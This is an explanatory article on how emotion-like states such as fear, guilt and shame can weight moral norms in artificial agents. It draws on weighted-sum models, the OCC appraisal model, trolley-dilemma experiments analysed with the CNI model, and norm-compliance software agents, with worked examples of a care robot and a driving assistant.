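# Emotion-like weighting of moral norms in artificial agents

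## What is norm weighting, and where can emotion enter it?

Emotion-like weighting of moral norms is a way for an artificial agent to choose between actions. A norm is a rule stating what an agent must, must not or may do in given circumstances. The agent compares its options against several moral norms at once, gives each a norm weight, which is a number for how much it counts, and lets an emotion-like state influence the comparison. This internal state is modelled on an emotion, such as fear or guilt, and affects behaviour somewhat as an emotion does in people, but the term does not imply that the agent feels anything. In some agents, programmers wrote both the weights and the emotions as explicit formulas. Large language models have no such formulas, but they learned concepts of emotion from human text, and those concepts may affect their moral choices too.

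Emotion-like weighting of norms draws on computational morality and affective computing, two fields that have mostly developed separately. According to the handbook chapter *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023), most computational work on morality concerns moral decision making, and far less deals with moral emotions. Affective computing, the study of systems that recognise, express or simulate emotion, has produced dozens of emotion models, many for game characters and virtual assistants. *Normative Emotional Agents*, by Argente, Del Val and colleagues, reviews software agents that combine norms with emotions, but compares only eight designs in detail.

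### Norms, conflicts and weights

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, which enough people in the community follow and demand that others follow. This demand separates norms from habits and tastes. For example, queueing to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is not, because people who take milk don't demand that others do the same.

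They use this definition to derive what an agent would need in order to handle norms as people do. It must distinguish prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions because they affect planning differently. A prescription creates a goal, a prohibition stops the pursuit of one, and a permission leaves current goals unchanged. The agent must also recognise its context. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms that people named belonged to only one scene. For each norm, the agent must separately estimate how many people follow it and how strongly they demand it. It must also organise its norms, probably in a network with a core and a periphery, because checking every plan against every norm would take too much computation.

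Learning all this by watching people is hard, especially for prohibitions, because someone who obeys one usually does nothing visible. An agent that learns only to reproduce behaviour also has no representation of the norms behind it, so it cannot recognise that two norms conflict or explain how it resolved the conflict. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend starting with built-in norms and letting the agent revise them based on instruction, people's behaviour and its consequences, and approval and disapproval.

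Norms vary in how strongly they demand or prohibit an action. English speakers distinguish what is "frowned upon" from what is "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues put such degrees on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). A norm's distance from the midpoint then serves as its weight, so norms at 0.1 and 0.9 are equally strong but point in opposite directions.

Weights start to matter when norms conflict, that is, when every available action breaks at least one of them. Malle and colleagues would have the agent keep the total cost of its violations as low as possible, with stronger norms costing more to break. The simplest formula for this is a weighted sum:

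score(a) = w₁ · s₁(a) + w₂ · s₂(a) + … + wₙ · sₙ(a)

Here *a* is an action, wᵢ is the weight of norm *i*, and sᵢ(a) is how well the action satisfies that norm, from −1 if it breaks the norm to +1 if it satisfies it fully. The agent takes the action with the highest score. If each action either fully satisfies or fully breaks each norm, the score equals the total weight of all norms minus twice the weight of the broken ones, so the agent picks the action whose broken norms have the least total weight.

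Designers may also leave some norms out of the sum and treat them as hard constraints, which no weight on other considerations can override. The agent rules out every action that breaks a hard constraint and scores only the rest. A very large weight does not give the same guarantee, because enough small norms on the other side can outweigh any finite weight, and an emotion-like state that multiplies their weights can reduce the number needed. However, two hard constraints can conflict and leave the agent with no permitted action.

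### A care robot's choice

Suppose a care robot knows that a patient living at home is at risk of a serious fall, and the patient has asked it to keep this private. The robot can tell the family or stay silent. Confidentiality has a weight of 0.6 and harm prevention 0.4. Silence satisfies the confidentiality norm (+1) and breaks the harm-prevention norm (−1); telling the family does the reverse. A fear-like state then raises the harm-prevention weight by 60%, from 0.4 to 0.64.

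| Option | Confidentiality | Harm prevention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent, no fear | +0.60 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| Tell the family, no fear | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Stay silent, with fear | +0.60 | −0.64 | −0.04 |
| Tell the family, with fear | −0.60 | +0.64 | +0.04 |

Without fear the robot stays silent. With fear it tells the family. The tipping point is a rise of 50%, which brings the two weights level; a rise of 40% would leave silence ahead by 0.04 to −0.04. So a moderate emotion-like state changes verdicts only where the norms are already fairly close, and a tester who tried this robot on lopsided cases alone would find no effect of fear at all. (How far a designer should let weights move is a separate problem.)

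The arithmetic is the same whatever caused the fear, but whether the reversal is a good thing depends on the cause. If the robot saw the patient stumble on the stairs an hour ago, the risk is now higher than the ordinary level that the weight of 0.4 suited, and the fear is a crude but reasonable way of registering that. If the fear is instead left over from a smoke alarm in another patient's home that morning, the robot breaks a confidence even though the patient, the risk and the promise have not changed.

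Psychologists call an emotion integral if it is caused by the choice or case being judged, and incidental if it carries over from something unrelated. In *Emotion and Decision Making*, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) give the example of someone choosing between investments, whose fear of losing the money is integral and whose fear about an upcoming speech is incidental. They call integral feeling a "normatively defensible" input to a decision, and incidental feeling irrelevant to it. In practice, the two blend. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) imagine a person eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving child. Their reaction to the child and their good mood from the weather both contribute to the feeling that guides their decision, and they may mistake the mood for a response to the child.

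Ethical stability means giving the same verdict whenever the morally relevant facts are the same. A distortion is a change of verdict caused by an emotion-like state when no morally relevant fact has changed. Human fidelity is how closely an agent's choices, or the process behind them, match those of people. Since people carry leftover emotions into unrelated judgments, a robot that breaks the confidence after the smoke alarm might match people closely but lack ethical stability. Designers who want both human fidelity and ethical stability have to decide which human reactions to match.

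An integral emotion can still distort a decision, even though it is about the choice at hand. Lerner and colleagues give the example of people who are afraid of flying and drive instead, although driving the same distance is much more likely to kill them. The robot could make the same kind of mistake if a graphic description of the patient's risk raised its fear more than a table of figures showing the same risk.

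### Five places where emotion can enter

In the worked example, fear changed a weight, but an emotion-like state can also act in other places. Several of these appear in the emotion-imbued choice model, a general account of human decisions by Lerner and colleagues. For the robot, the places are as follows.

- Which norms the agent notices. The sum covers only the norms that the agent has activated. A frightened robot might activate harm prevention and never bring up confidentiality, which amounts to giving confidentiality a weight of zero. In people, Lerner and colleagues report, emotions can change which aspects of a choice someone attends to and can reduce how many they consider.
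- The weights of those norms, as in the worked example.
- The predicted outcomes. Fear may push up the robot's estimate of how likely a fall is. An emotion can also be one of the outcomes: if the robot predicts a guilt-like state after telling the family, that prediction can count against telling. Lerner and colleagues treat such predicted emotions as ordinary inputs to a rational choice, quite unlike the emotions a person has while choosing.
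- The choice itself. A strong enough state could cut the comparison short, so that the robot calls the family before it has scored anything. The idea that emotion serves as an interrupt, breaking into ongoing thought when a neglected goal needs attention, goes back at least to the work of Herbert Simon in the 1960s.
- Learning afterwards. If telling the family turns out badly, a guilt-like state could raise the weight of confidentiality in later cases. An incidental emotion does more lasting damage here, because the altered weight remains after the emotion has gone.

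It can be hard to tell from an agent's verdicts which of these is happening. In the weighted sum, multiplying the harm weight by 1.6 gives the same score as multiplying the harm norm's satisfaction values by 1.6. But a raised weight applies to every patient the robot deals with until the fear fades, whereas a revised estimate of one patient's danger applies only to that patient, and a nurse can check it against the facts. This is a reason for designers who have the choice to let fear of a real danger change the prediction rather than the weight.

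Existing designs use emotion in some of these places more than in others. Of the eight designs that Argente and colleagues compared, four use emotion when the agent reasons about whether to comply with a norm, and five generate emotions when an agent keeps or breaks one. Only one uses emotion to enforce social norms, and none uses it to help an agent turn a social norm into a principle of its own. Argente and colleagues propose an abstract architecture that would do all of this. For instance, a new taxi driver could infer from other drivers' anger that drivers should not take customers out of turn.

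### Appraisal and the OCC model

An agent also needs a way to enter an emotion-like state. Most builders rely on appraisal, the evaluation of an event against goals and norms that produces an emotion or an emotion-like state. Marsella, Gratch and Petta describe this process as a loop in *Computational Models of Emotion*. The agent assesses how an event bears on its goals and beliefs and represents the result in a few variables, such as how desirable the event is, how likely it is and who is to blame for it. Rules then turn these variables into an emotion and its intensity. The emotion changes what the agent thinks or does, which changes its situation, and the agent then appraises the new situation.

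The rules usually come from a 1988 book by Ortony, Clore and Collins, whose initials give the OCC model its name. The model sorts 22 emotions by what the agent is reacting to. Events are desirable or undesirable and lead to emotions such as joy, distress, hope and fear. Actions are praiseworthy or blameworthy and lead to pride or shame when the agent did them, and to admiration or reproach when someone else did. Objects are appealing or unappealing and lead to love or hate. Four compound emotions, including anger and remorse, respond to both an action and its results.

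Norms enter mainly through the judgment of actions. When a taxi driver jumps the queue at a station, the extra fare is a desirable event that gives the driver grounds for joy, but the act breaks a norm, which also gives grounds for shame. The other drivers, who see the breach and lose the fare, may react with reproach or anger. Similarly, the care robot's fear would come from appraising a possible fall and its shame from appraising its own breach of confidence, and the two would push the decision in opposite directions.

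Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck (2017), in *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence*, call OCC the standard model for generating emotions in artificial characters, and add that many developers think they will never need another. Smith and Carette (2022), in *What Lies Beneath*, surveyed 67 computational models of emotion. Smith's thesis, *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), counts 46 uses of OCC for producing emotions, against 15 for the next theory, that of the psychologist Klaus Scherer. Developers usually choose OCC because it is easy to program and they can follow it without training in psychology. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) still describes it as "computationally friendly". Popularity and ease of use do not show that OCC is right about people, and Ortony, Clore and Collins offered their account of each emotion as a proposal, not an established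 fact.

The OCC model names the variables that make an emotion stronger and proposes combining them in a weighted function, but it leaves open both the weights and the form of the function, which makes it awkward to use for norm weighting. Smith's thesis lists 14 models whose builders filled this gap with functions or values that had no clear empirical basis. An agent that weighs norms also needs a number for how much a given intensity of fear should add to the weight of a given norm. The 60% in the care-robot example is an invented number of this kind, and the verdict depended on it.

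How an agent stores its emotions also affects whether it can tell which ones are relevant to a decision. An OCC emotion starts out linked to its cause, such as a particular fall or fire. Some agents keep that link. Others, as Marsella and colleagues describe, merge recent emotions into a general mood, often a point in a space with two or three dimensions such as pleasure and arousal, and typically keep no record of which events contributed to it. If such a mood then adjusts norm weights, the robot cannot discount its fear from the morning's smoke alarm while keeping its fear from the patient's stumble. An agent that records each emotion's cause along with its intensity can at least check whether that cause belongs to the current case.

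## How do emotions change people's moral choices?

A designer who wants to replace invented numbers, such as the care robot's 60%, with ones that match human behavior needs to know how fear, guilt, sadness and amusement each affect people's moral choices. That includes the direction and size of each effect and the mechanism behind it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge imaginary cases where a norm against harming someone conflicts with the chance to save others.

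### The trolley and the footbridge

In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person and save five, yet most people approve of throwing the switch and object to pushing the stranger. An agent that only counted deaths would approve of both acts, and an agent with a hard constraint against killing would refuse both, so an agent needs some other way to tell the cases apart if it is to match people's judgments.

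If someone accepts the sacrifice, psychologists call the answer utilitarian, because the sacrifice has better consequences overall. If someone refuses, they call the answer deontological, because it respects a norm against killing. These labels don't identify the person's motive, since someone might approve of the push out of concern for the five or out of indifference to the stranger.

In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged cases of both kinds. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, report that two regions linked to emotion, the medial frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate gyrus, were especially active when people considered the footbridge and similar dilemmas. The more active these regions were, the less likely people were to accept the sacrifice.

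From this and later work, Greene and colleagues proposed a dual-process account of moral judgment. In this account, people have a fast, automatic aversion to direct harm, while slower, more effortful reasoning compares the outcomes. The two processes usually favor the same choice. They conflict in the footbridge case, where a person approves of pushing only if reasoning overrides the aversion. The switch case arouses little aversion, which leaves little for reasoning to override. In terms of norm weights, the norm against killing weighs more when the agent would have to kill with its own hands, and the extra weight comes from an integral emotion.

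Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps to process emotion, accept such sacrifices more often than other people do. Healthy people show signs of physical stress when they accept one, but these patients don't. Avramova and Inbar think this evidence is less clear than it looks. The damaged region also supports planning and taking other people's perspectives, so the patients may fail to see how their answer will look to others. The stress in healthy people may also be worry about what others will think of them.

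A more basic limitation of brain scans is that they can't show whether an emotion influences a moral judgment, as Strohminger (2017) explains in *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*. They show only that the two occur at about the same time. The emotion could be a by-product, or it could even come after the judgment. To show that emotion changes the judgment, researchers have to change the emotion.

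### A comedy clip before the footbridge

In *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) tested how mood affects moral judgment. They reasoned that if aversion stops people from pushing the man off the footbridge, a good mood should offset some of that aversion and lead more people to approve of pushing him. The same mood should make no difference to judgments in the trolley dilemma, where there is little aversion to offset.

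The 79 participants watched five minutes of either comedy from *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a small Spanish village. The comedy group then rated their mood at 4.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.77 for the documentary group. Next, everyone judged both dilemmas, which appeared in random order among questions unrelated to morality. Of the 41 people who had seen the comedy, 10 called pushing the man appropriate, compared with 3 of the 38 who had seen the documentary, so the odds of approval were 3.8 times as high after the comedy. Large majorities of both groups approved of throwing the switch (33 of 37 after the comedy, 38 of 40 after the documentary).

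The clip had nothing to do with the man or the five workers, so an incidental emotion distorted people's judgment. But the evidence is thin. If one of the ten approvers had answered the other way, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. The group sizes are also inconsistent, since the paper reports 38 people in the documentary group for one dilemma and 40 for the other. And 31 of the 41 amused participants still refused to push.

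Pleasant feelings don't all affect moral choices in the same way. Avramova and Inbar cite a later experiment in which amusement again made people more willing to accept a sacrifice, but elevation, the uplift people feel when they see great goodness, made them less willing. An agent with a single mood variable running from bad to good could not reproduce both results.

### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

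Even if the comedy effect is real, the footbridge dilemma cannot show what caused it. Amused people might care more about saving five lives, care less about the norm against killing, or be more willing to act. Any of these would make them more likely to approve of the push.

Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the CNI model to separate these possibilities, in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). Their participants judge four versions of each of six scenarios, for a total of 24 dilemmas. In two versions of one scenario, the participant is a surgeon who could kill a patient and use the organs for other patients, which a norm forbids. In the other two, a different surgeon is about to kill the patient and the participant can intervene, which a norm requires. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good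 in the other.

The model treats each answer as the end of a short series of steps:

1. With probability C, the person gives whichever answer has the better consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, the person gives the answer that fits the norm.
3. If neither consequences nor the norm settles the matter, the person declines to act with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

C therefore measures sensitivity to consequences, N sensitivity to norms, and I a general preference for inaction, where an I of 0.5 is neutral. Many student samples have values close to C = 0.20, N = 0.30 and I = 0.50. Suppose a person with these values faces a forbidden act that would do more good than harm. Following the consequences means acting, so the person can refuse in two ways. They can follow the norm, with probability (1 − C)N = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or follow neither the consequences nor the norm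 and choose inaction, with probability (1 − C)(1 − N)I = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. The total probability of refusal is 0.52. The table gives the formula for every version, the result for these starting values, and the result when a single parameter changes.

| Version | Probability of not acting | Starting values | N falls to 0.15 | C rises to 0.29 | I falls to 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act, more good than harm | (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)I | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
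| Forbidden act, more harm than good | C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)I | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Required act, more good than harm | (1−C)(1−N)I | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Required act, more harm than good | C + (1−C)(1−N)I | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The top row shows the footbridge type of case, where refusals fall from 52% to 46% whichever parameter changes. A researcher who used only that version could not tell the three explanations apart. In the other rows, the results depend on which parameter changes. For instance, if an emotion weakens sensitivity to norms, people become more willing both to kill the patient themselves and to stand by while a colleague does it.

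Subtraction and division are enough to recover the parameters from the answers. For either norm, the refusal rate rises by C when the act changes from doing more good than harm to doing more harm than good, so C = 0.72 − 0.52 = 0.20. The gap between the first and third rows is (1 − C)N, or 0.24, and dividing it by 0.8 gives N = 0.30. The third row is (1 − C)(1 − N)I, so I = 0.28 ÷ 0.56 = 0.50. Because there are four rates and only three parameters, the data can also contradict the model, which requires the gap between the first two rows to equal the gap between the last two. These gaps rarely match exactly in real data, so researchers use software to find the best-fitting values and test whether the mismatch is larger than expected by chance.

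Some of the first results complicated the dual-process account. Earlier researchers had found that people doing a second mental task at the same time give fewer utilitarian answers, apparently because comparing outcomes takes effort. If so, the extra task should lower C. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reviews two experiments in which the extra task had no significant effect on C but raised I, the general reluctance to act, from 0.47 to 0.52 in one and from 0.46 to 0.55 in the other.

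The model also explains why people who score high on psychopathy approve of sacrifices more often than others, even though they aren't thought to care more about the greater good. In one comparison, their sensitivity to consequences (C) was 0.13, against 0.27 for low scorers, and their sensitivity to norms (N) was zero, against 0.36. They accepted the sacrifice because the norm against it didn't influence them. An artificial agent could match the most common human verdicts on the trolley and footbridge cases for equally unsuitable reasons.

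### What each emotion changed

Researchers have used the CNI model to study several induced emotions. In each experiment, one group went through a procedure meant to arouse the emotion, another went through a neutral procedure, and both then judged the dilemmas. Where the table gives figures, the neutral group's come first, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Emotion | C (consequences) | N (norms) | I (inaction) |
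|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, 2018 | no significant effect | lower* | no significant effect |
| Sadness, 2018 | no significant effect | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Anger, 2018 | no significant effect | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Guilt | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.30, 0.44* | 0.45, 0.41 |
| Sadness, 2024 | 0.31, 0.42* | 0.19, 0.14 | 0.48, 0.48 |
| Fear, 2024 | 0.27, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.58* |

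*Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2018) reports six experiments with 727 people in total. Its finding on happiness supports Valdesolo and DeSteno's result but changes how to interpret it. Happy people paid less attention to norms of both kinds, including those that require someone to help. They did not become more concerned with saving lives or more willing to act.

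In the guilt experiment, 170 college students wrote for eight minutes, half about something in their lives that made them feel guilty and half about the layout of the laboratory. The guilty students then followed norms more often, with no change in C and no significant change in I. On the six footbridge-type dilemmas alone, the two groups hardly differed, with the guilty students accepting 2.89 sacrifices on average and the others 3.14. A researcher who used only these traditional dilemmas would have concluded that guilt had no effect. The team could not rule out that another negative emotion would have had the same effect, because the comparison group recalled nothing unpleasant.

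In *Effects of Sadness and Fear in Public Events on Moral Judgments*, Zheng, Qin and Zhao (2024) tested the effects of sadness in 130 people and fear in 128. They showed participants news reports or surveillance footage of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake and played matching music throughout the task. Sadness raised C and fear raised I. The sadness result conflicts with the 2018 null result, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to their stronger method of arousing emotion. But their sad participants rated their sadness at only 2.90 out of 7, against 2.30 in the neutral group. The neutral group had watched a report on Covid-19 case numbers, which may not have been neutral.

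The fear result conflicts with the care-robot example, in which fear made the robot act. In Zheng and colleagues' study, frightened participants became less inclined to act in general, even when a norm required action and acting would do good. A robot built on this pattern would be more likely to stay silent when afraid. But the participants' fear was incidental, and fear for a particular patient might well work differently.

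The neutral groups also suggest that these figures are imprecise. They judged the same 24 dilemmas with no induced guilt, sadness or fear, yet their N ranged from 0.15 to 0.30, a spread about as large as the effect of guilt.

### Does emotion help to make the judgment?

Avramova and Inbar separate three claims that researchers often treat as one. The weakest, which almost nobody disputes, is that emotions follow from moral judgments, as when people see something wrong and get angry. A stronger claim is that emotions amplify judgments, so that an act people already consider wrong seems worse when they are angry or disgusted. The strongest is that emotions can give moral significance to things that had none, or even that judging something to be wrong consists of having an emotion.

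An experiment on anger supports amplification but also shows a limit to it. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) showed people a video of a man beating up a helpless teenager. Some viewers learned that the man had been punished, and others that he had escaped punishment. All of them then judged people in unrelated stories whose carelessness had harmed someone. Anger at the attacker was incidental to these judgments, yet it led to harsher punishments among viewers who believed he had escaped punishment, and only among them. To reproduce this, an agent would need to record whether the wrong that caused its anger had been dealt with.

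The best-known evidence for the strongest claim concerns disgust. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an arbitrary word. Including the word in short stories made wrongdoing seem worse, and produced some disapproval of a student who was only choosing topics for a discussion. Other researchers induced disgust with bad smells, a dirty room or a bitter drink, and also found harsher judgments.

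These effects shrank when Landy and Goodwin's *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies that had induced incidental disgust. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it fell to roughly zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Landy and Goodwin regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could produce the effect. A later replication attempt by other researchers also cast doubt on the effect. In 2025, psychologists still disagreed about whether moral wrongs cause physical disgust or whether people only use the word figuratively.

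People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of 0.23 across 512 estimates from more than 72,000 people. But a correlation between two traits doesn't show that feeling disgusted in the moment changes a person's judgment. The correlation also may not be specific to disgust, since Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, found that sensitivity to many kinds of feeling predicts extreme judgments on many topics.

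The failure of the disgust experiments leaves open whether disgust or fear at an act itself shapes people's judgment of it. Strohminger argues that incidental emotion, which is induced separately from the case, is a poor guide to integral emotion, which is a response to the case. An induced emotion is already present when someone starts reading and can direct their attention to some details over others, whereas an integral emotion begins only after the relevant facts have appeared. She adds that if sadness lowered people's scores in a mathematics exam, nobody would conclude that arithmetic depends on emotion.

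Incidental emotion is easy to induce in a laboratory, so researchers know more about it than about integral emotion. This is awkward for designers, who have more reason to build integral emotion into a moral agent. Much of the evidence on integral emotion still comes from brain scans and studies of patients.

### The dispute over the CNI model

The findings on guilt, happiness, sadness and fear also depend on whether C, N and I measure what they are named for. Baron and Goodwin (2020) argue in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that they often don't. One objection is that a preference for inaction can itself come from a norm, such as the medical rule "first, do no harm". Another is that the model uses a single N for both the norm against killing a patient and the much weaker norm to stop a colleague from doing so.

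Baron and Goodwin's main evidence is the rate of "perverse" answers, which go against both the norm and the consequences. In two of the four versions of each scenario, the norm and the consequences recommend the same choice, so hardly anyone should give a perverse answer. In one of the original experiments, about 30% of answers to these versions were perverse. Baron and Goodwin suspected that participants disagreed with the researchers about what the norm was or which outcome was worse. In one scenario, for example, the researchers assumed that a norm requires paying a ransom to guerrillas because it saves a hostage, but many people believe in a norm against paying ransoms.

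They gave 100 people two of the original scenarios and asked each person which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. Between 26% and 40% of the answers were perverse by the researchers' classification, depending on the version, compared with 4% to 9% by the participants' own.

In their 2020 reply, Gawronski and colleagues say that N describes only how answers differ between the two norms, regardless of what people are thinking when they answer. They report that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. They accept some of the criticism, including that inaction can reflect a norm. They also rechecked each scenario and found that the ransom case was faulty. Changing its norm had no effect on answers in six of eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Leaving it out altered the significance of only one of 24 comparisons,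 but they advise researchers to drop it. All the emotion experiments in the table above used the full set of 24 dilemmas, including the faulty scenario.

In a second paper, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) concede that the model fits well but reply that a well-fitting model can still give wrong parameter values. They imagine a choice between two cancer screening tests, one that everyone can have and one that saves more lives but is available to only half the population. Suppose half the participants choose equal treatment, half choose to save more lives, and nobody gives a perverse answer. Then C is 0.5 and N is 1, and no answers remain from which to estimate I. The model works only if some participants give perverse answers, and ambiguous scenarios produce those answers.

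An emotion might therefore change how people read an ambiguous case without changing their sensitivity to norms. A guilty student may notice a duty that others miss, or expect a worse outcome, and either would still appear as a change in N or C. So the experiments can't show whether guilt changes the weight of a norm, as in the care-robot example, or acts earlier, by changing which norms people notice and what outcomes they predict.

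On balance, the exchange suggests that the direction of a shift is more informative than its size, though more data would be a better guide than my assessment.

### What a designer can take from the experiments

People's responses to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas differ reliably enough to use in designing agents. In Valdesolo and DeSteno's documentary group, 95% approved of flipping the switch and 8% approved of pushing the man. A designer can also safely assume that people react emotionally to moral violations and that the reaction depends on the type of violation. This can help the designer decide which events should put an agent into an emotion-like state.

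How that state affects the next decision is much less certain. The evidence is best for happiness, since two research teams using different methods found that it made people more willing to break a norm against harm. The guilt result is statistically strong, and the researchers confirmed it with a second method of analysis, but it comes from one experiment. The findings on sadness conflict, and the fear result needs repeating. Anger had no significant effect on choices in the dilemmas but affected how severely people wanted to punish, so its influence may depend on the kind of judgment.

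None of these experiments gives a value for an agent's norm weights. In the CNI model, N is the share of a group's answers that follow the norm, among those not determined by the consequences. A rise in N from 0.30 to 0.44 could mean that everyone followed norms slightly more often, or that a few people began to follow them every time. The model also treats each answer as determined by either the consequences or the norm, whereas both always contribute to a weighted sum.

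A designer can use the four versions to test an agent. The agent runs on many scenarios with its guilt-like state switched on and then off, and the designer compares the changes in C, N and I with those in people. If the state is supposed to strengthen norms, the agent should refuse more forbidden acts and perform more required ones. If it only refuses more often, it has become passive. The footbridge dilemma alone would not show whether the agent was following norms more strongly or had become passive.

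## How can shame and fear support norm compliance in software agents?

The experiments on people provide no weights for shame or fear, so programmers have chosen their own. Most of them started from the practical problem that an agent that counts only rewards and penalties has no reason to obey a norm nobody enforces. People often obey such norms anyway, partly because they would be ashamed not to, and since 2001 researchers have tried to give software agents a similar reason.

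Alexander Staller and Paolo Petta built one of the first of these agents and described it that year in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. They used an existing simulation of a food shortage in which agents move, eat and attack one another. Argente and colleagues recount that a "finder-keeper" norm forbade attacks on agents that were eating their own food. In the original simulation, agents that followed the norm attacked far less often than agents that merely avoided stronger opponents. Staller and Petta let hunger compete with the norm. Their agents appraised the situation, and the intensity of the result helped determine whether they obeyed. Two years later, Bazzan and colleagues ran a similar simulation with anger, joy, resentment and pity. Agents with both norms and emotions ended up stronger and attacked less than agents with norms alone. In both programs, the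 norms were fixed if-then rules.

### Three reasons to obey

A more detailed formula comes from Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*. They follow the social theorist Jon Elster, who held that self-interest, expected rewards and penalties, and emotions such as shame all help to sustain norms. For each norm that applies, their agent calculates its willingness to obey, from −1 to 1:

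willingness = (w₁ · interest + w₂ · sanctions + w₃ · emotion) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The three factors also range from −1 to 1, and their weights range from 0 to 1. These weights describe the agent's personality, not the norms, and stay the same whichever norm the agent is considering.

Interest is how desirable the required act itself is or, for a prohibition, how desirable it is to refrain. The agent calculates interest by taking the average strength of the desires the act would serve and subtracting the average strength of those it would frustrate.

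The sanctions factor covers the reward for obeying and the penalty for disobeying. If the agent wants the reward with strength *a* and wants to avoid the penalty with strength *b*, the factor is a + b − ab, which is at least as large as either value but never exceeds 1. Two negative values combine as a + b + ab, and values with opposite signs are added. The rule comes from MYCIN, an early medical expert system. Criado and colleagues assume that every violation is penalized, though a designer could weight the penalty by the chance of getting caught.

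Emotion has two parts, both taken from the OCC model. Shame equals the salience of the norm that the agent would break, a number from 0 to 1 for how important it believes society considers that norm. If the act falls under several norms, the highest salience counts. Fear depends on what the agent predicts will happen if it disobeys:

fear = −(p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …) / (p₁ + p₂ + …)

Here *p* is the probability of each predicted consequence and *d* its desirability. A negative result counts as hope, because the agent expects to gain from the violation. If fear is positive, it combines with shame by the same MYCIN rule (shame + fear − shame × fear). Hope subtracts from shame and can cancel it.

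An agent of this kind predicts shame and fear and counts the prediction as a reason, but it never enters either state. Some robots, by contrast, enter a guilt-like state after a violation and then restrict what they do next. The model's ethical decisions are also more stable because it has no mood that could carry over from one case to another. For example, a smoke alarm in another patient's home could not affect the decision.

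The agent compares its willingness with a threshold, usually 0.1, and there are three possible outcomes.

- Above 0.1, it obeys, which means that it adds a desire to do what the norm requires.
- From −0.1 to 0.1, it ignores the norm and acts as it would have done anyway.
- Below −0.1, it deliberately violates the norm, adding a desire to do the opposite.

A driver who ignores a speed limit may still happen to drive slowly, but one who deliberately violates it has made speeding a goal. Criado and colleagues illustrate deliberate violation with pregnant women who leave their seat belts off because they believe this is safer for the baby.

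### Heavy rain and a fast car

The main example is a software assistant that plans a driver's route and speed. A norm requires drivers to slow down in heavy rain or pay a fine. The driver wants to show off a new, fast car in a crowded area, so the desire not to slow down has a strength of 0.9. This makes the interest value −0.9. Fines there are low, so the desire to avoid one has a strength of only 0.25. Obeying earns no reward, so the sanctions value is also 0.25.

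The traffic authority has given the norm its highest priority, so shame is 1. The assistant believes that failing to slow down has a 25% chance of causing an accident, which the driver wants to avoid with a strength of 1. Fear is therefore −(0.25 × −1) / 0.25 = 1, and shame and fear together give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With all three weights at 1:

willingness = (−0.9 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.12

This is just above the threshold, so the assistant obeys the norm. If the driver's desire to show off had been 0.95 instead of 0.9, the assistant would have ignored it.

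"Obeys" is also too strong a word here. The strength of the new desire to slow down depends on willingness (*w*) and on how far the norm applies (*r*), which is 0.75 because the weather service puts the chance of heavy rain at 75%. The formula rw / (1 − r − w + 2rw) gives a strength of 0.29. The agent still has a desire to keep up its speed, with a strength of 0.9. Another part of the agent has to reconcile the two desires. Criado and colleagues leave that part to earlier work, so the example ends before the agent decides whether to slow down.

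### How much depends on the emotion weight

Criado and colleagues compare only weights of 0 and 1. The values in between show how delicate the result is. If the other two weights stay at 1 and the emotion weight is *w*, the formula for the heavy-rain case becomes:

willingness = (w − 0.65) / (w + 2)

The assistant obeys if the result exceeds 0.1, which requires w > 0.85 / 0.9, or about 0.94. It deliberately speeds if the result is below −0.1, which happens when w < 0.45 / 1.1, or about 0.41.

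| Emotion weight | Willingness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.325 | deliberately violates |
| 0.4 | −0.104 | deliberately violates |
| 0.5 | −0.060 | ignores |
| 0.9 | 0.086 | ignores |
| 0.95 | 0.102 | obeys |
| 1 | 0.117 | obeys |

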